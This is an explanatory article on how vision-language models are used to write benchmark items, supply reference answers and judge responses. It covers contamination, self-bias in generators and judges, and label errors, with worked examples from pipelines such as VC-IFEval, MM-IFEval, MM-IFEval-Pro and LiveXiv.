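# Vision-language models as writers and judges of benchmark items: biases, contamination and quality checks

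## How vision-language models came to write and mark tests

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are collections of test items with a fixed procedure for scoring responses. For years, people wrote the items and the correct answers, and a short program marked the responses. Since about 2023, benchmark builders have given much of this work to language models and VLMs, sometimes to the same model that later ranks first. How reliable the scores are then depends on which parts of the work a model did and who checked it.

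### One item and four jobs

A benchmark item might consist of a photograph of a busy street, a task, two constraints and a reference. The task is to describe the scene. The constraints, which are conditions that a response must meet, are that the description mentions only what the pedestrians are doing and is no longer than 25 words. The reference, which is the answer that the benchmark uses as its standard, is "Two people are crossing the road and a third is on the phone." *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar street scene to explain instructions that depend on the image.

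Producing and marking a test item involves four jobs, and a model can do any one of them or all four. The first is to write the item, choosing a task that suits the photograph and constraints that suit the task. A model that does this is called a generator. The second is to filter out drafts that are contradictory, trivial or unanswerable, as many are. The third is to supply the reference answer, which here means counting the people in the picture. The fourth is to judge the tested model's response. The risks differ between jobs. A generator with little imagination produces dull items, while a model that miscounts the pedestrians when supplying the reference gives the item a wrong answer.

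*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses models to write test items but only code to mark the final responses. A VLM chooses tasks for each image, and a language model adds constraints and the code to check them. A VLM then answers every draft item, and the item is kept only if the answer passes the code, which removes items whose constraints contradict each other. Because no model marks the responses, every constraint has to be one that code can check. A program can count the words in a sentence, for example, but it cannot tell whether the sentence fits the photograph.

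### Why builders handed the jobs over

Annotation by hand is expensive. For the dataset that made visual question answering a standard task, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015, *VQA*) needed about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images and some 10 million answers. Ji, Ge and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models as Automated Aligners for Benchmarking Vision-Language Models*) used GPT-4 to generate about 3.5 million question-and-answer sets, and gave the labour of annotation as a main reason.

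Tests also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's expected standard error. A value near 1 means that the gap is small compared with that error. The standard error depends on the number of test items, but the paper uses the square root of that number so that very large tests do not dominate. On a test of 10,000 items, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90% give an index of 0.78, which the paper classes as high. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied, all of them text-only, were saturated.

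Image tests are in a similar state. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 VLMs on 23,250 items from 18 widely used sets, and the models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. Builders who expect a test to become too easy soon have good reason to want a cheap way to make the next one. It is less clear whether a model-written replacement lasts. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated tests saturated more slowly, though the groups of tests they compared also differed in age.

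Marking is a further difficulty. *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes the scoring rule of the original VQA set, which compares an answer with those of ten people and awards min(matches/3, 1). An answer that three people also gave earns full marks, and one that two people gave earns two thirds. This works for short answers such as "two" or "red" but fails on the street item, where "A couple use the crossing while a woman takes a call" is correct and shares hardly a word with the reference. The builder must either keep to questions with very short answers or use a marker that understands paraphrase.

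Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, describe how defences against test items leaking into training data changed. Early image benchmarks withheld the test labels and scored submissions on a central server. Later ones drew on exams, textbooks and public web pages, and the models they tested had trained on web-scale data that outsiders could not inspect, so researchers began to search for overlap after the fact. Another defence is to keep writing new items that postdate any model's training data, which is far easier when a model writes them.

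### From crowd workers to model pipelines

People wrote both the questions and the answers for the first large test sets. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that the builders of VQA showed crowd workers an image and the questions already written for it, and asked for a different question that would "stump a smart robot". Other people answered the questions.

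Models began to take over writing and marking tests in 2023, though some benchmarks used them for only one of the two jobs. Ji and colleagues' comparison of that year's benchmarks lists SEED-Bench as model-written but marked by rules, and VisIT-Bench as human-made but marked by a model, while their own Auto-Bench used models for both. The early judges received only text. In *VisIT-Bench* (2023), GPT-4 received a written description of the image and chose the better of two responses. In *HallusionBench* (2023), it received the question, the reference and the response, and returned "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". By 2024, VLMs that could take the image as input were acting as judges, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they judged. On *MIA-Bench* (2024), a set of image tasks with several constraints each, GPT-4o's total score ranged from 0.81 to 0.91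 depending on which model did the marking.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) covers 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark for language models. The share with model-generated test material rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024 and has since stayed near one half. The share that used language models for scoring rose from zero in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024 and 40.3% in the first eight months of 2026. In those eight months, 25.3% of the papers had both model-generated material and model scoring.

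These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, and only about 26% of the 2026 papers involve images. A language model assigned the labels, and Wang checked a sample of 100 papers only for whether they belonged in the collection, so the accuracy of the labels is unmeasured. A paper with both labels may use different models in the two roles, and most such papers also draw on human or real-world material.

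BenchHarness, which Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, automates benchmark creation about as fully as any system so far. A user states in a sentence what the test should measure. The model GPT-6.1-Sol then breaks the request into subtasks, searches for annotated datasets, writes the questions and reference answers, and reviews its own drafts. Xiong and colleagues built 16 benchmarks of 200 items each this way, seven of them for images and text.

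### How a score can go wrong

Suppose that two models, A and B, answer the street item, and that a response earns one point if it fits the photograph and meets both constraints, and zero otherwise.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or parts of them, in a tested model's training data. If B trained on a web page containing the photograph and its reference, B can earn the point by reproducing the sentence about two people crossing and one on the phone from memory, without making out any of them in the photograph.

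Generator self-bias is the inflation of a model's score, relative to other models, on a test that it wrote or labelled itself. Suppose model A writes the reference answer for an image and misses a fourth pedestrian, half hidden behind a van. When A takes the test, it misses the same pedestrian, so its answer matches the reference and is marked correct. Model B mentions the fourth pedestrian and is marked wrong for contradicting the reference, although its answer is better. The bias can also arise without any error in the reference, if A tends to write about the kinds of scene that it reads well.

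Judge self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own model's output higher than its quality warrants. This can happen even when the reference is perfect. For example, both responses deserve zero because they mention the van, which breaks the first constraint, but A, acting as judge, passes its own response and fails B's. When a judge also overscores related models, such as others from its developer, this is called family bias.

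The missing pedestrian and the biased judge need separate fixes, a corrected reference for the first and a new judge for the second. If A does every job, both faults can shift its score in the same direction, and neither can be detected from the final score alone.

### Agreement, rank and the blind run

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right. To find out whether a judge deserves trust, researchers usually have people mark some of the same responses and report percentage agreement, the share of verdicts on which the judge and the people coincide. Percentage agreement flatters a judge when nearly all responses deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement that two markers would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes a response, then kappa = (p − e)/(1 − e). It is 1 for perfect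 agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two invented sets of 100 verdicts:

| | Even set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Judge and human both fail | 45 | 5 |
| Only the judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the human passes | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the lopsided set, each marker passes 90 out of 100 responses, so by chance they would agree on a pass 81% of the time and on a fail 1% of the time. A judge that passed everything would also agree with this human 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

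*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of reading engineering drawings, reports both raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The majority verdict of three language-model judges matched a human reviewer's on 86 of 90 responses (95.6% agreement, kappa 0.902). On the 30 responses about mechanical drawings, agreement was 93.3% and kappa was 0.815. On the 19 responses where the judges had split two to one, agreement was lower than for the mechanical drawings, at 89.5%, but kappa was almost the same, at 0.791. This is because the figures imply lower chance agreement in the split group, about 50% compared with 64% in the mechanical group. In groups this small, a single changed verdict moves agreement by three to five points.

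In this check, the judges and the human reviewer compared the response with the reference without looking at the drawing. A high kappa therefore shows that the judges apply the reference as a person would. It does not show whether the reference is right or whether the few disagreements all favour one tested model.

People often care more about how models rank than about their scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same n models as 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks; identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. When Yuan and colleagues cut their pool to 7,262 items, the old and new rankings of 27 models had a correlation of 0.98, even though the average score fell by 20.3%. Rank correlation is rather insensitive to favouritism. If a biased test lifted one of 27 models from fifth place to first and left the others in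 the same relative order, the correlation with the true order would still be 0.994.

In a blind run, a model answers the items with the images removed. The idea dates back to VQA, whose creators also had people answer questions without the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's blind accuracy by its normal accuracy, and reports that four leading 2025 models kept on average 70–80% of their scores on six benchmarks.

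Such a ratio needs careful reading. A model that scores 60% with images and 45% without keeps three quarters of its score, but guessing alone yields 25% on questions with four options. The rest may come from clues in the wording, general knowledge or leaked items, and the run alone is not enough to tell which. On the street item, for example, a model without the image could write "Two people are crossing the road" because people in street photographs are usually doing so. Asadi and colleagues add the habits of models that generate questions to the possible clues. They also found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment.

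### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of what is known about a benchmark comes from its builders. They can establish how they made the items, what checks they ran and how hard current models find the benchmark, but BenchHarness shows the limits of such an account. Human reviewers judged 98.2% of its items correct, but they verified the reference answers with help from GPT-6.1-Sol, the model that had written those answers. GPT-6.1-Sol was also one of the two models that rated the items' quality. It then scored highest on five of the seven image-text sets and tied for the lead on a sixth. It may be the strongest model in the comparison, which included no other OpenAI system of its generation, but generator self-bias would produce the same results.

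A controlled experiment can separate the two explanations. The researcher keeps the photographs and the tested models fixed, changes only the generator, and checks whether any model does better on the test it wrote than its results on the other tests would predict. The same design works for judges if the researcher keeps the responses fixed and changes only the judge. However, many experiments on generators have used text-only models, so applying their results to image tests is an inference.

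An audit checks a benchmark's finished items against the photographs. People do this alone or with models, and the check would reveal the pedestrian behind the van. The auditors can then count and correct the wrong references, but they would have to rescore the models to learn whether the errors had helped the model that made them.

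## Builders' accounts of model-written tasks and constraints

Tests of instruction following show how much of an item a model can write. In these tests, a response has to complete a task about an image and meet several constraints. For *MIA-Bench* (2024), people wrote the instructions for all 400 items by hand, following three principles: a person had to be able to carry out the instruction, the instruction could not contain its own answer (as "What color is the green object?" does), and the task had to require the image. Later builders had models write the instructions and needed other ways to ensure those properties.

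*MIA-Bench* also shows why such items are awkward to score. GPT-4o marks each response out of ten, with the points divided among the parts of the instruction. In one example, the tested model must imagine being the dog in a photograph and list two objects it can see without moving its head, in bullet points and within 20 words. Keeping to the dog's view is worth four points, and the other three parts are worth two each. GPT-4o's own response lost two points for listing a car the dog would have to turn round to see. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 lost two for listing three objects, and XComposer2 lost two for leaving out the bullet points. All three scored 8, although only GPT-4o had misjudged the scene. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MMIFEvol*, object that existing tests combine task solving and constraint following in one score, and they use three separate metrics instead.

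### From a photograph to an item

A pipeline called VC-IFEngine drafted the 300 items in VC-IFEval, which He and colleagues released in January 2026. The example below follows the pipeline's steps for one image, a photograph of a busy street at dusk with a crowd, some traffic and a police officer beside a barrier. The paper prints a finished set of constraints for a similar scene, and the details of the earlier steps are invented to match.

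The photograph comes from one of three existing collections (ALLaVA, Visual Genome and LLaVA-Instruct-150k) and must score above 0.50 on the IC9600 complexity metric, which measures how much visual information an image contains. The mean and median scores of the images that He and colleagues sampled were both about 0.50, so this threshold removes roughly half the pool. An object-recognition system, the Recognize Anything Model, then identifies what is in the picture, and the pipeline favours images whose contents are easy to distinguish. The builders say they do this because very complicated images can confuse the VLMs that write the tasks and constraints. The test therefore leans towards pictures that VLMs could already read fairly well.

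The next step is to write the task. Suppose the photograph came with the question "What colour is the bus?" A model decides whether the question is open enough to take visual constraints. This one isn't, so the model chooses a replacement from a list of 18 templates, such as one that asks for all visible objects and their relative positions, and rewrites it to suit the picture: "Describe this busy street and how the people and vehicles are positioned." If the original question had been "Describe the picture", the model would have kept it and made it more specific. In both cases the rewritten task is one sentence, and the model is not allowed to add constraints yet.

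The constraints come from a pool of ten types. Five concern what is visible: positions, attributes, comparisons, counts and written text. The other five require inference or imagination, and cover cause and time, mood, viewpoint, hypothetical changes and abstract ideas. The model selects the six types that best suit the image and the task. Any six different types include at least one from the second group.

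A VLM then turns each type into a constraint for this particular photograph. For the street, the printed set asks a response, in paraphrase, to do six things:

1. Focus on how people and vehicles are arranged in the left half.
2. Compare how dense the crowd is in the foreground and background.
3. Take the point of view of a police officer who is standing by the barrier.
4. Note how the colours of the street lights and the sky contrast.
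5. Count the vehicles on the main street.
6. Analyse how the lighting and atmosphere convey urban vibrancy.

The VLM reviews its six constraints for contradictions, heavy overlap and drift from the task. It returns "Pass" or describes the problems and suggests small changes. A strict reviewer might want changes even to the printed example, since a police officer inside the scene would not see the same foreground and background as someone looking at the photograph.

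For the test set, people then refined the surviving items to remove ambiguities, and GPT-4o finally looked for any remaining conflicts and reduced them. He and colleagues do not report how many drafts they discarded, how many people refined the items or how often those people changed an item. They also do not describe any human check after GPT-4o's pass.

The finished item has no reference answer for the number of vehicles on the main street, so the judge has to count them each time it marks a response. A training example from the same pipeline asks for the total number of chairs in a conference room, and the model response gives "at least 16". Anyone marking that response has to count the chairs and also decide whether a lower bound is good enough.

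### Half a score for following, half for looking

VC-IFEval marks each response in two ways. In the direct evaluation, GPT-4o receives the image, the response and the constraints, and gives each constraint 1 or 0. In the comparative evaluation, the tested model answers the same prompt again without the image, and a judge decides whether having the image influenced the answer. With N items, the model's score is

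S = (1/2N) Σ (CFAᵢ + IISᵢ),

where CFAᵢ is the constraint-following accuracy on item i and IISᵢ, the image influence score, is 1 if the image made a difference and 0 if it did not.

The paper defines CFA as the proportion of constraints met, but it also describes combining the verdicts into one binary score per item. Suppose a response to the street item meets five of the six constraints and the judge finds that the image influenced it. The item contributes (5/6 + 1)/2, or about 0.92, if CFA is a proportion, but only 0.5 if CFA is a binary score that requires all six constraints.

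The comparative half of the test is the more original part, and is meant to catch models that follow instructions by writing plausible text without looking at the image. The paper describes the comparison as showing whether the image leads to better constraint satisfaction. In the printed prompt, however, the judge only has to answer "Influenced" or "Not influenced", and is told not to assume that it can see the image. A response that reports nine vehicles when there are six can still earn the point, because the figure looks like visual evidence. The direct judge might catch the mistake if it counts correctly itself.

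A high influence score is therefore evidence that a model used the image, but not that it read the image correctly. This matters because He and colleagues publish only the combined score. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 67.3% could come from 67.3% on both halves, or from 100% on image influence and 34.6% on the constraints.

### What the annotators checked

Two trained annotators checked samples from the pipeline's two companion training sets. VC-IFInstruct pairs 10,000 instructions with responses by Qwen2.5-VL-32B. VC-IFDPO adds a worse, "rejected" response to each one, so that a model in training can learn from the contrast. He and colleagues report five results:

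| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets at least 83% of its constraints | 200 samples from VC-IFInstruct | 84% valid |
| Both annotators prefer the chosen response to the rejected one | 200 pairs from VC-IFDPO | 80% valid |
| Annotators confirm the violations that the judge reported | 400 instances from VC-IFDPO | 90% agreement |
| Annotators and the judge agree when comparing responses with and without the image | The same 400 instances | 92% agreement |
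| GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL give the same direct verdict | The same instances | 86% agreement |

None of this material comes from the 300 test items, which people and GPT-4o refined further. The test items may well be better than the training samples, but the study did not measure this.

The first result also describes responses more than items. A good item fails the check if Qwen2.5-VL-32B miscounts the chairs. A valid sample can also contain a violation, because a response that meets five of six constraints (83.3%) is valid. With five constraints, meeting four (80%) is not enough, so the response has to meet all five. Still, the 84% suggests that most of the constraints are clear enough for a model to follow and a person to verify.

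The 90% figure has a larger gap, because annotators reviewed only negative samples, checking whether each constraint the judge marked as broken really was. This check can't detect violations the judge missed. Suppose responses break 150 of 600 constraints, and the judge reports 100 violations, of which 90 are real. Annotators will agree with 90% of its reports, although it missed 60 violations, or 40% of the total. A lenient judge that reports only blatant violations would score even higher.

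The negative samples were also relatively easy to mark. For 80% of the VC-IFDPO pairs, the builders produced the rejected response by withholding half of the constraints from the model that wrote it. A model that was not asked to count vehicles will usually give no count. In real use, the judge marks responses from models that were given every constraint, and it has to tell a correct count from a wrong one.

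The study reports 92% agreement on comparisons but does not give the agreement expected by chance, which would be high if the image influences nearly every response. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL agreed 86% of the time, so the verdicts do not depend entirely on one judge. But two judges can make the same mistake, and the study does not report which was right when they differed.

Some of the constraints leave room for disagreement between people too. The paper reports overall agreement of 0.86 between the annotators, on a measure it credits to Cohen, who introduced kappa. In its one printed annotation example, a description of a ski resort, kappa was 0.62. The annotators agreed on four of the five constraints. The fifth was to consider the overall mood and atmosphere, and only one of the two annotators passed it, although the response called the atmosphere "dynamic and lively".

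He et al. acknowledge that their evaluation relies heavily on GPT-4o and may inherit its biases. They see little alternative, because the constraints change with every image and are hard to check with fixed rules.

### Constraints that need no picture

VC-IFEval was partly a response to MM-IFEval, a test of 400 items from an earlier pipeline that Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *MM-IFEngine*. Like VC-IFEval's pipeline, the earlier one filters images by complexity and recognisable objects, adapts existing questions or has GPT-4o propose tasks, and then adds constraints. But its constraints mostly concern the text of the response. They come in 32 types, including word limits, tense, tone and required keywords, and each item has 5.1 on average. For the question "What are the chefs doing?", for example, the model required 20 to 30 words, set a rule about capital letters and banned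 any mention of the chefs' gender or specific utensils.

Ding and colleagues kept finding contradictions even after they had told the model to choose compatible constraints. Many questions from existing datasets call for a short answer, while many of the constraints only make sense for a long one. For these questions, they first selected suitable constraint types, and the model then chose among them and wrote the wording. A further model call removed constraints that still did not fit. For the test set, human annotators reviewed the items, and a model then checked for conflicts again.

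The marking is a mixture of code and model judgment. By the list in the supplement to *MM-IFEngine*, the 32 types divide as follows:

| How the constraint is marked | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 7 | Write exactly four paragraphs |
| Code and a judge | 3 | Mention a keyword exactly three times |
| A judge reads the response | 16 | Include a cause and effect in each paragraph |
| A judge compares two responses | 6 | Use a positive and encouraging tone |

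When code marked the responses, a language model first chose the checking function and extracted its settings, such as the numbers 20 and 30 from "between 20 and 30 words". People reviewed all of these choices. Using code for such checks is sensible because it counts words more reliably than a judge does.

For a constraint on tone, the comparative method has the tested model answer twice, once with the constraint and once with a nearly identical prompt that omits it. The judge then decides whether the first response comes closer to what the constraint requires. Each model is therefore compared with its own unconstrained response, so the reference differs between models. A model that is cheerful by default may gain nothing from a request for a positive tone, because its two responses are equally cheerful, while a model whose default style is flat can pass with a modest improvement. VC-IFEval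 also compares two responses by the same model, but it removes the image and keeps the constraints.

In the published conference version, Ding and colleagues report that people and the model-based marking agreed on 90.74% (147) of the 162 constraints in a sample of 30 items. They do not break down the 15 disagreements by marking method or state how many were violations that the judge missed.

More fundamentally, He and colleagues object that a model can satisfy many of MM-IFEval's constraints without seeing the image. In their example, the model must imagine being the photographer and explain why it took the picture, in the style of a personal journal, with a title, three paragraphs and two main points with bulleted details. A model that was not given the image wrote an entry about a moment of stillness in a busy city, and He and colleagues judged that it met all the constraints. The entry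 as printed lacks the bulleted details, but the objection still holds because none of the constraints depends on what the photograph shows. Ding and colleagues had themselves criticised earlier tests for constraints that were only weakly connected to the image.

It is less clear how much of MM-IFEval the objection applies to, since He and colleagues do not report a blind run on the whole test. It applies best to the 300 "compose-level" items, which are open-ended. The other 100 "perception-level" items have reference answers that depend on the image. One asks which letters on a poster remain visible when its right half is covered. GPT-4o scored 71.5% on the compose-level items and 44.0% on the perception-level ones. Its overall score of 64.6% is closer to the compose-level score because those items make up three quarters of the test.

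The same objection applies to VC-IFEval. The six constraints for the street photograph mention a crowd, vehicles, a barrier, a police officer and street lights, which already describes the scene fairly well. A model without the image could invent the rest. The direct judge would then have to detect that the details were wrong, with the comparison against a blind response as a second check.

### Rules in place of a judge

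In MM-IFEval-Pro, from September 2026, Xiao and colleagues instead score responses with code alone, which rules out judge bias. MM-IFEval used code to check ten of its 32 constraint types and left others, such as strict formats and the first letters of sentences, to a judge. MM-IFEval-Pro has functions that check for valid JSON, title case, first letters and many other properties. Its test set has 1,279 items in Chinese and English, with an average of three constraints each.

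Rules can be wrong too. For example, an English word counter would treat a whole Chinese sentence as very few words, because Chinese does not put spaces between words. Xiao and colleagues therefore wrote separate functions that count words in English and characters in Chinese. They also recorded which languages each type of constraint suits, so that the pipeline does not apply capital-letter constraints to Chinese text.

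The pipeline's last stage, which keeps an item only if a VLM's answer passes every rule, is a solvability check. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, a text-only test of long conversations, write the condition as a product:

pass(x, r) = v₁(x, r) × v₂(x, r) × … × vₖ(x, r),

where x is the item, r is the response and each v is 1 if the response meets that constraint and 0 if it does not. The product is 1 only when every constraint is met. A single response with a product of 1 proves that the constraints are compatible, because it meets them all at once. This is stronger evidence than the verdict of a model that has merely read the constraints and found no conflict, which is what the VC-IFEngine and MM-IFEngine pipelines rely on before people review the items.

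The proof covers only what the rules measure. One item in Xiao and colleagues' paper asks for a humorous social media post about a crowded supermarket, in exactly four sentences of 5 to 20 characters each. The rules don't test whether the post is funny, and because the instruction describes the supermarket as busy, a model could write a passing response without seeing the photograph.

The check also removes sound items that are too hard for the checking model. If that model solves an item with probability p on each of k independent attempts, the item is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Xiao and colleagues describe a single answer per item, so an item that the model solves one time in five has a 20% chance of being kept. Xu and colleagues allow up to eight answers, which raises the chance to 83%. For an item that the model solves one time in twenty, the chance is 5% with one answer and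 34% with eight.

A filter of this kind tends to keep the simpler items, because each extra constraint is another chance to fail. In the text-only *ComplexIF*, most of the tasks that survived had a single constraint, and a few constraint types dominated. The builders rebalanced the set by discarding some of them, which left 1,245 tasks in the part of the test that code marks. Xiao and colleagues describe trying to balance tasks and constraints before the solvability check but not after it. They also do not name the VLM that answered the drafts or report how many items were eliminated as a result.

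A test can still be hard after every task has been checked for solvability. On the code-marked part of *ComplexIF*, the best of 14 models met every constraint in 48.4% of tasks, although GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved each task at least once during construction. Solving a task once in eight attempts is much easier than solving it in a single attempt. The solvability check also holds only while the code stays the same, and a later change to a checking function affected three of the tasks. It is harder to tell how much models can still improve on MM-IFEval-Pro. Without its hijacking items, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, already met 81.21% of the constraints on average before any training on the pipeline's data, and the published comparison includes no leading proprietary model.

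The greater drawback of giving up the judge is that it limits the kinds of constraint that can be checked. Apart from the hijacking items, nearly all of MM-IFEval-Pro's constraint types concern length, wording, number format or layout. For the pedestrian description, code could enforce the 25-word limit and reject a response containing "car" or "bus". It would still accept "a red double-decker waits at the lights", which breaks the constraint to mention only what the pedestrians are doing.

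Code can check a visual constraint without a judge if someone has recorded the right answer in advance. In MM-IFEval-Pro's localisation tasks, the tested model gives the coordinates of a box around an object, and a rule compares this box with one from an existing annotated dataset. The rule computes intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A rule could check a count of the vehicles in the street in the same way, but someone would first have to count them correctly.

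Other builders use both code and model judges. *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instruction following on video, uses code to check requirements such as length and format, and a model judge to check constraints on meaning or video content. Xu and colleagues recommend a similar division after scoring the same text-only responses with three judges. Changing the judge moved a model's score by five to nine points but left the ranking almost unchanged, and they advise readers to rely more on the ranking than on the scores.

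## Builders' accounts of model-written questions and answers

When a model writes both the question and its reference answer, misreading the image can make that answer wrong, which is called a label error. In VC-IFEval, the judge had to count the vehicles on the main street for every response. A pipeline that writes reference answers counts them once, and any miscount stays in the answer key.

Auto-Bench gives an early measure of how often such errors occur before anyone filters the items. In 2023, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions using only text: captions, the coordinates of boxes around objects, relationships such as "next to", and transcriptions of any writing in the picture. This input would include a pedestrian half hidden behind a van only if an annotator had recorded one. People then checked 800 of the resulting sets of question, answer and reasoning, and found the answer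 appropriate in 84.5% of them and every part valid in 76.25%. Crowd workers later selected about 28,500 good sets for the test.

Ji and colleagues also had ten people rank 120 samples, 20 from each of six datasets, on coherence and difficulty. Auto-Bench did slightly better than a human-made set on counting (a mean rank of 1.37 against 1.63, where lower is better) and ranked between two established sets on general perception. This suggests that GPT-4's questions read much like those people write, though a coherent, difficult question can still have a wrong answer.

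### From a scientific figure to a test question

By 2024 the model writing the questions could take the image as input. For *LiveXiv*, Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write questions about figures and tables in scientific papers too recent for the tested models to have trained on. The first version drew on 250 papers from ten fields and had 7,328 questions on figures and 9,000 on tables. No person took part in making them.

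For each figure, a parsing program extracts the image and its caption. GPT-4o writes a detailed description from these, then uses the description and the figure to write questions and answers. For each table, GPT-4o receives the image and the data as text, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from faulty arithmetic or reasoning than from misreading. With a chart, GPT-4o may have to estimate the height of a bar from the image, and a mistake in its description can carry over into the answer key. The tested models receive the image and a list of options, and reply with a letter.

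GPT-4o scored only 60.3% on figures and 54.5% on tables in the test it helped write. Shabtay and colleagues found this surprising, and changing the prompts, image resolution and other settings made little difference. GPT-4o may have scored poorly because it had the captions and table data when it wrote the answers but not when it took the test. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that the reference answers are wrong.

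Two automatic filters screen the drafts. In the first, a text-only model, Llama-3.1-70B, answers each question repeatedly without seeing the image. Shabtay and colleagues discarded the questions it consistently got right, about 30% of the drafts. A hypothetical example is a question asking whether a paper's new method or an older baseline scores higher in a chart. Anyone who has read a few such papers would choose the new method. Repeating the run guards against lucky guesses, since a model guessing among four options has only a 1 in 256 chance of being right four times in a row.

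This filter does not check the answers, and it may raise the share that are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 drafts have wrong reference answers, and the 300 questions Llama answers "correctly" all have right ones, the remaining 700 still include all 100 errors, so the error rate rises from 10% to 14%. The filter can also remove errors. If GPT-4o misread a chart and gave the answer that the wording suggests, Llama may guess the same answer, and the filter will remove that question.

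### What the agreement check caught

In the second filter, Claude Sonnet receives the image, the question and GPT-4o's answer, and either agrees or disagrees with it. Shabtay and colleagues checked a subset by hand and report that this step reduced the proportion of questions with incorrect answers by 38.5% but also removed 6.15% of the valid question-answer pairs.

The two percentages have different bases. The 38.5% is most naturally read as a relative fall in the error rate, from before the check to after it. The 6.15% is a share of the questions that had correct answers to begin with. Shabtay and colleagues give neither the starting error rate nor the size of the subset, so the final error rate remains unknown. If the starting rate were 20%, their percentages would imply roughly the following for 1,000 questions:

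| | Before the check | Rejected | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 800 | 49 | 751 |
| Wrong answer | 200 | 95 | 105 |
| Share wrong | 20% | | 12.3% |

In this example, Claude approves more than half of the wrong answers, and a third of the questions it rejects are good. The odds that an answer is correct rise from 4 to 1 before the check to about 7 to 1 once Claude approves it. Claude would approve more than half of the wrong answers at any starting rate up to about 29%. If the 38.5% instead means the share of wrong answers that Claude rejected, then it approves 61.5% of them whatever the starting rate.

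Claude may have missed so many because it could see the answer it was checking. Suppose GPT-4o reads a bar in a chart as 68 when the true value is 62. A model that had to read the bar itself might get 62 and expose the error, but a model that only has to confirm 68 may see a bar somewhere in the sixties and agree. Having the checking model answer independently would be a stricter test, but it would also discard more good questions. Shabtay and colleagues expected that adding more checking models would remove difficult questions, so they used just one, of roughly GPT-4o's ability.

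The filter may also have favoured Claude, which led the next-best model by 8.8 points on figures and 21.4 on tables. Shabtay and colleagues acknowledge that the surviving questions may be ones Claude tended to answer correctly. Claude still came first when they swapped the two models' roles, but it may then have benefited from writing the test.

### Why similar averages do not vouch for the labels

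Shabtay and colleagues also manually verified 1,000 questions, half on figures and half on tables, and scored all 17 models on them. The models averaged 46.7% on figures in the full set and 47.3% in the verified set; on tables, they averaged 45.1% and 46.0%. Individual models' scores differed between the two sets by an average of 2.3 points on figures and 2.1 on tables. The abstract reports this as a deviation of under 2.5%, which the team takes as a sign that the pipeline is robust.

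Scores are not very sensitive to wrong labels, however. Let e be the share of references that are wrong, a the model's accuracy where the reference is right, and w the rate at which it happens to match a wrong one. Its score is then

S = (1 − e)a + ew,

which is e(a − w) lower than it would be with perfect labels. For a model with a = 47% and w = 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, an error rate of 10% lowers the score by only 2.2 points. A test with one wrong answer in ten could therefore show about the same deviation as LiveXiv. A model that guessed every answer would show no change at all, however many labels were wrong.

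Chance can produce a similar deviation, because a score based on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. Even with perfect labels, the models' scores would move by about 1.7 points on average. The observed movements are only slightly larger, so the comparison is consistent with either very few label errors or quite a lot.

Some models changed by more than the average. On the verified figure questions, Qwen2-VL gained 5.1 points, InternVL2-8B 4.6 and Claude 3.7. Strong models would gain like this if wrong labels in the full set had been penalising correct answers. GPT-4o gained only 0.3, which could mean that it had been matching its own errors, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. A count of the wrong answers among the 1,000 questions would have been much more informative, but Shabtay and colleagues report only the scores.

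Label errors can also pass for difficulty. To avoid running every model on each new version of the test, Shabtay and colleagues rerun as few as three to five and predict the other scores with a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

Here θ is the model's skill and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right, and when β is two units higher, the chance is 12%. If the reference answer is wrong, even skilled models usually "fail" the question, so the question gets a high β. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether such a question is really hard or has a wrong reference answer.

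### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBench-V*, had people check questions and answers at three levels of difficulty. In their pipeline, a VLM first writes a description of a scene, and the image generator Flux-1.1-Pro then draws it. An easy scene might be a polished red apple on a white surface, while a hard one might be a rain-streaked window that reflects a cosy room, with a cat on the sill and a city skyline outside.

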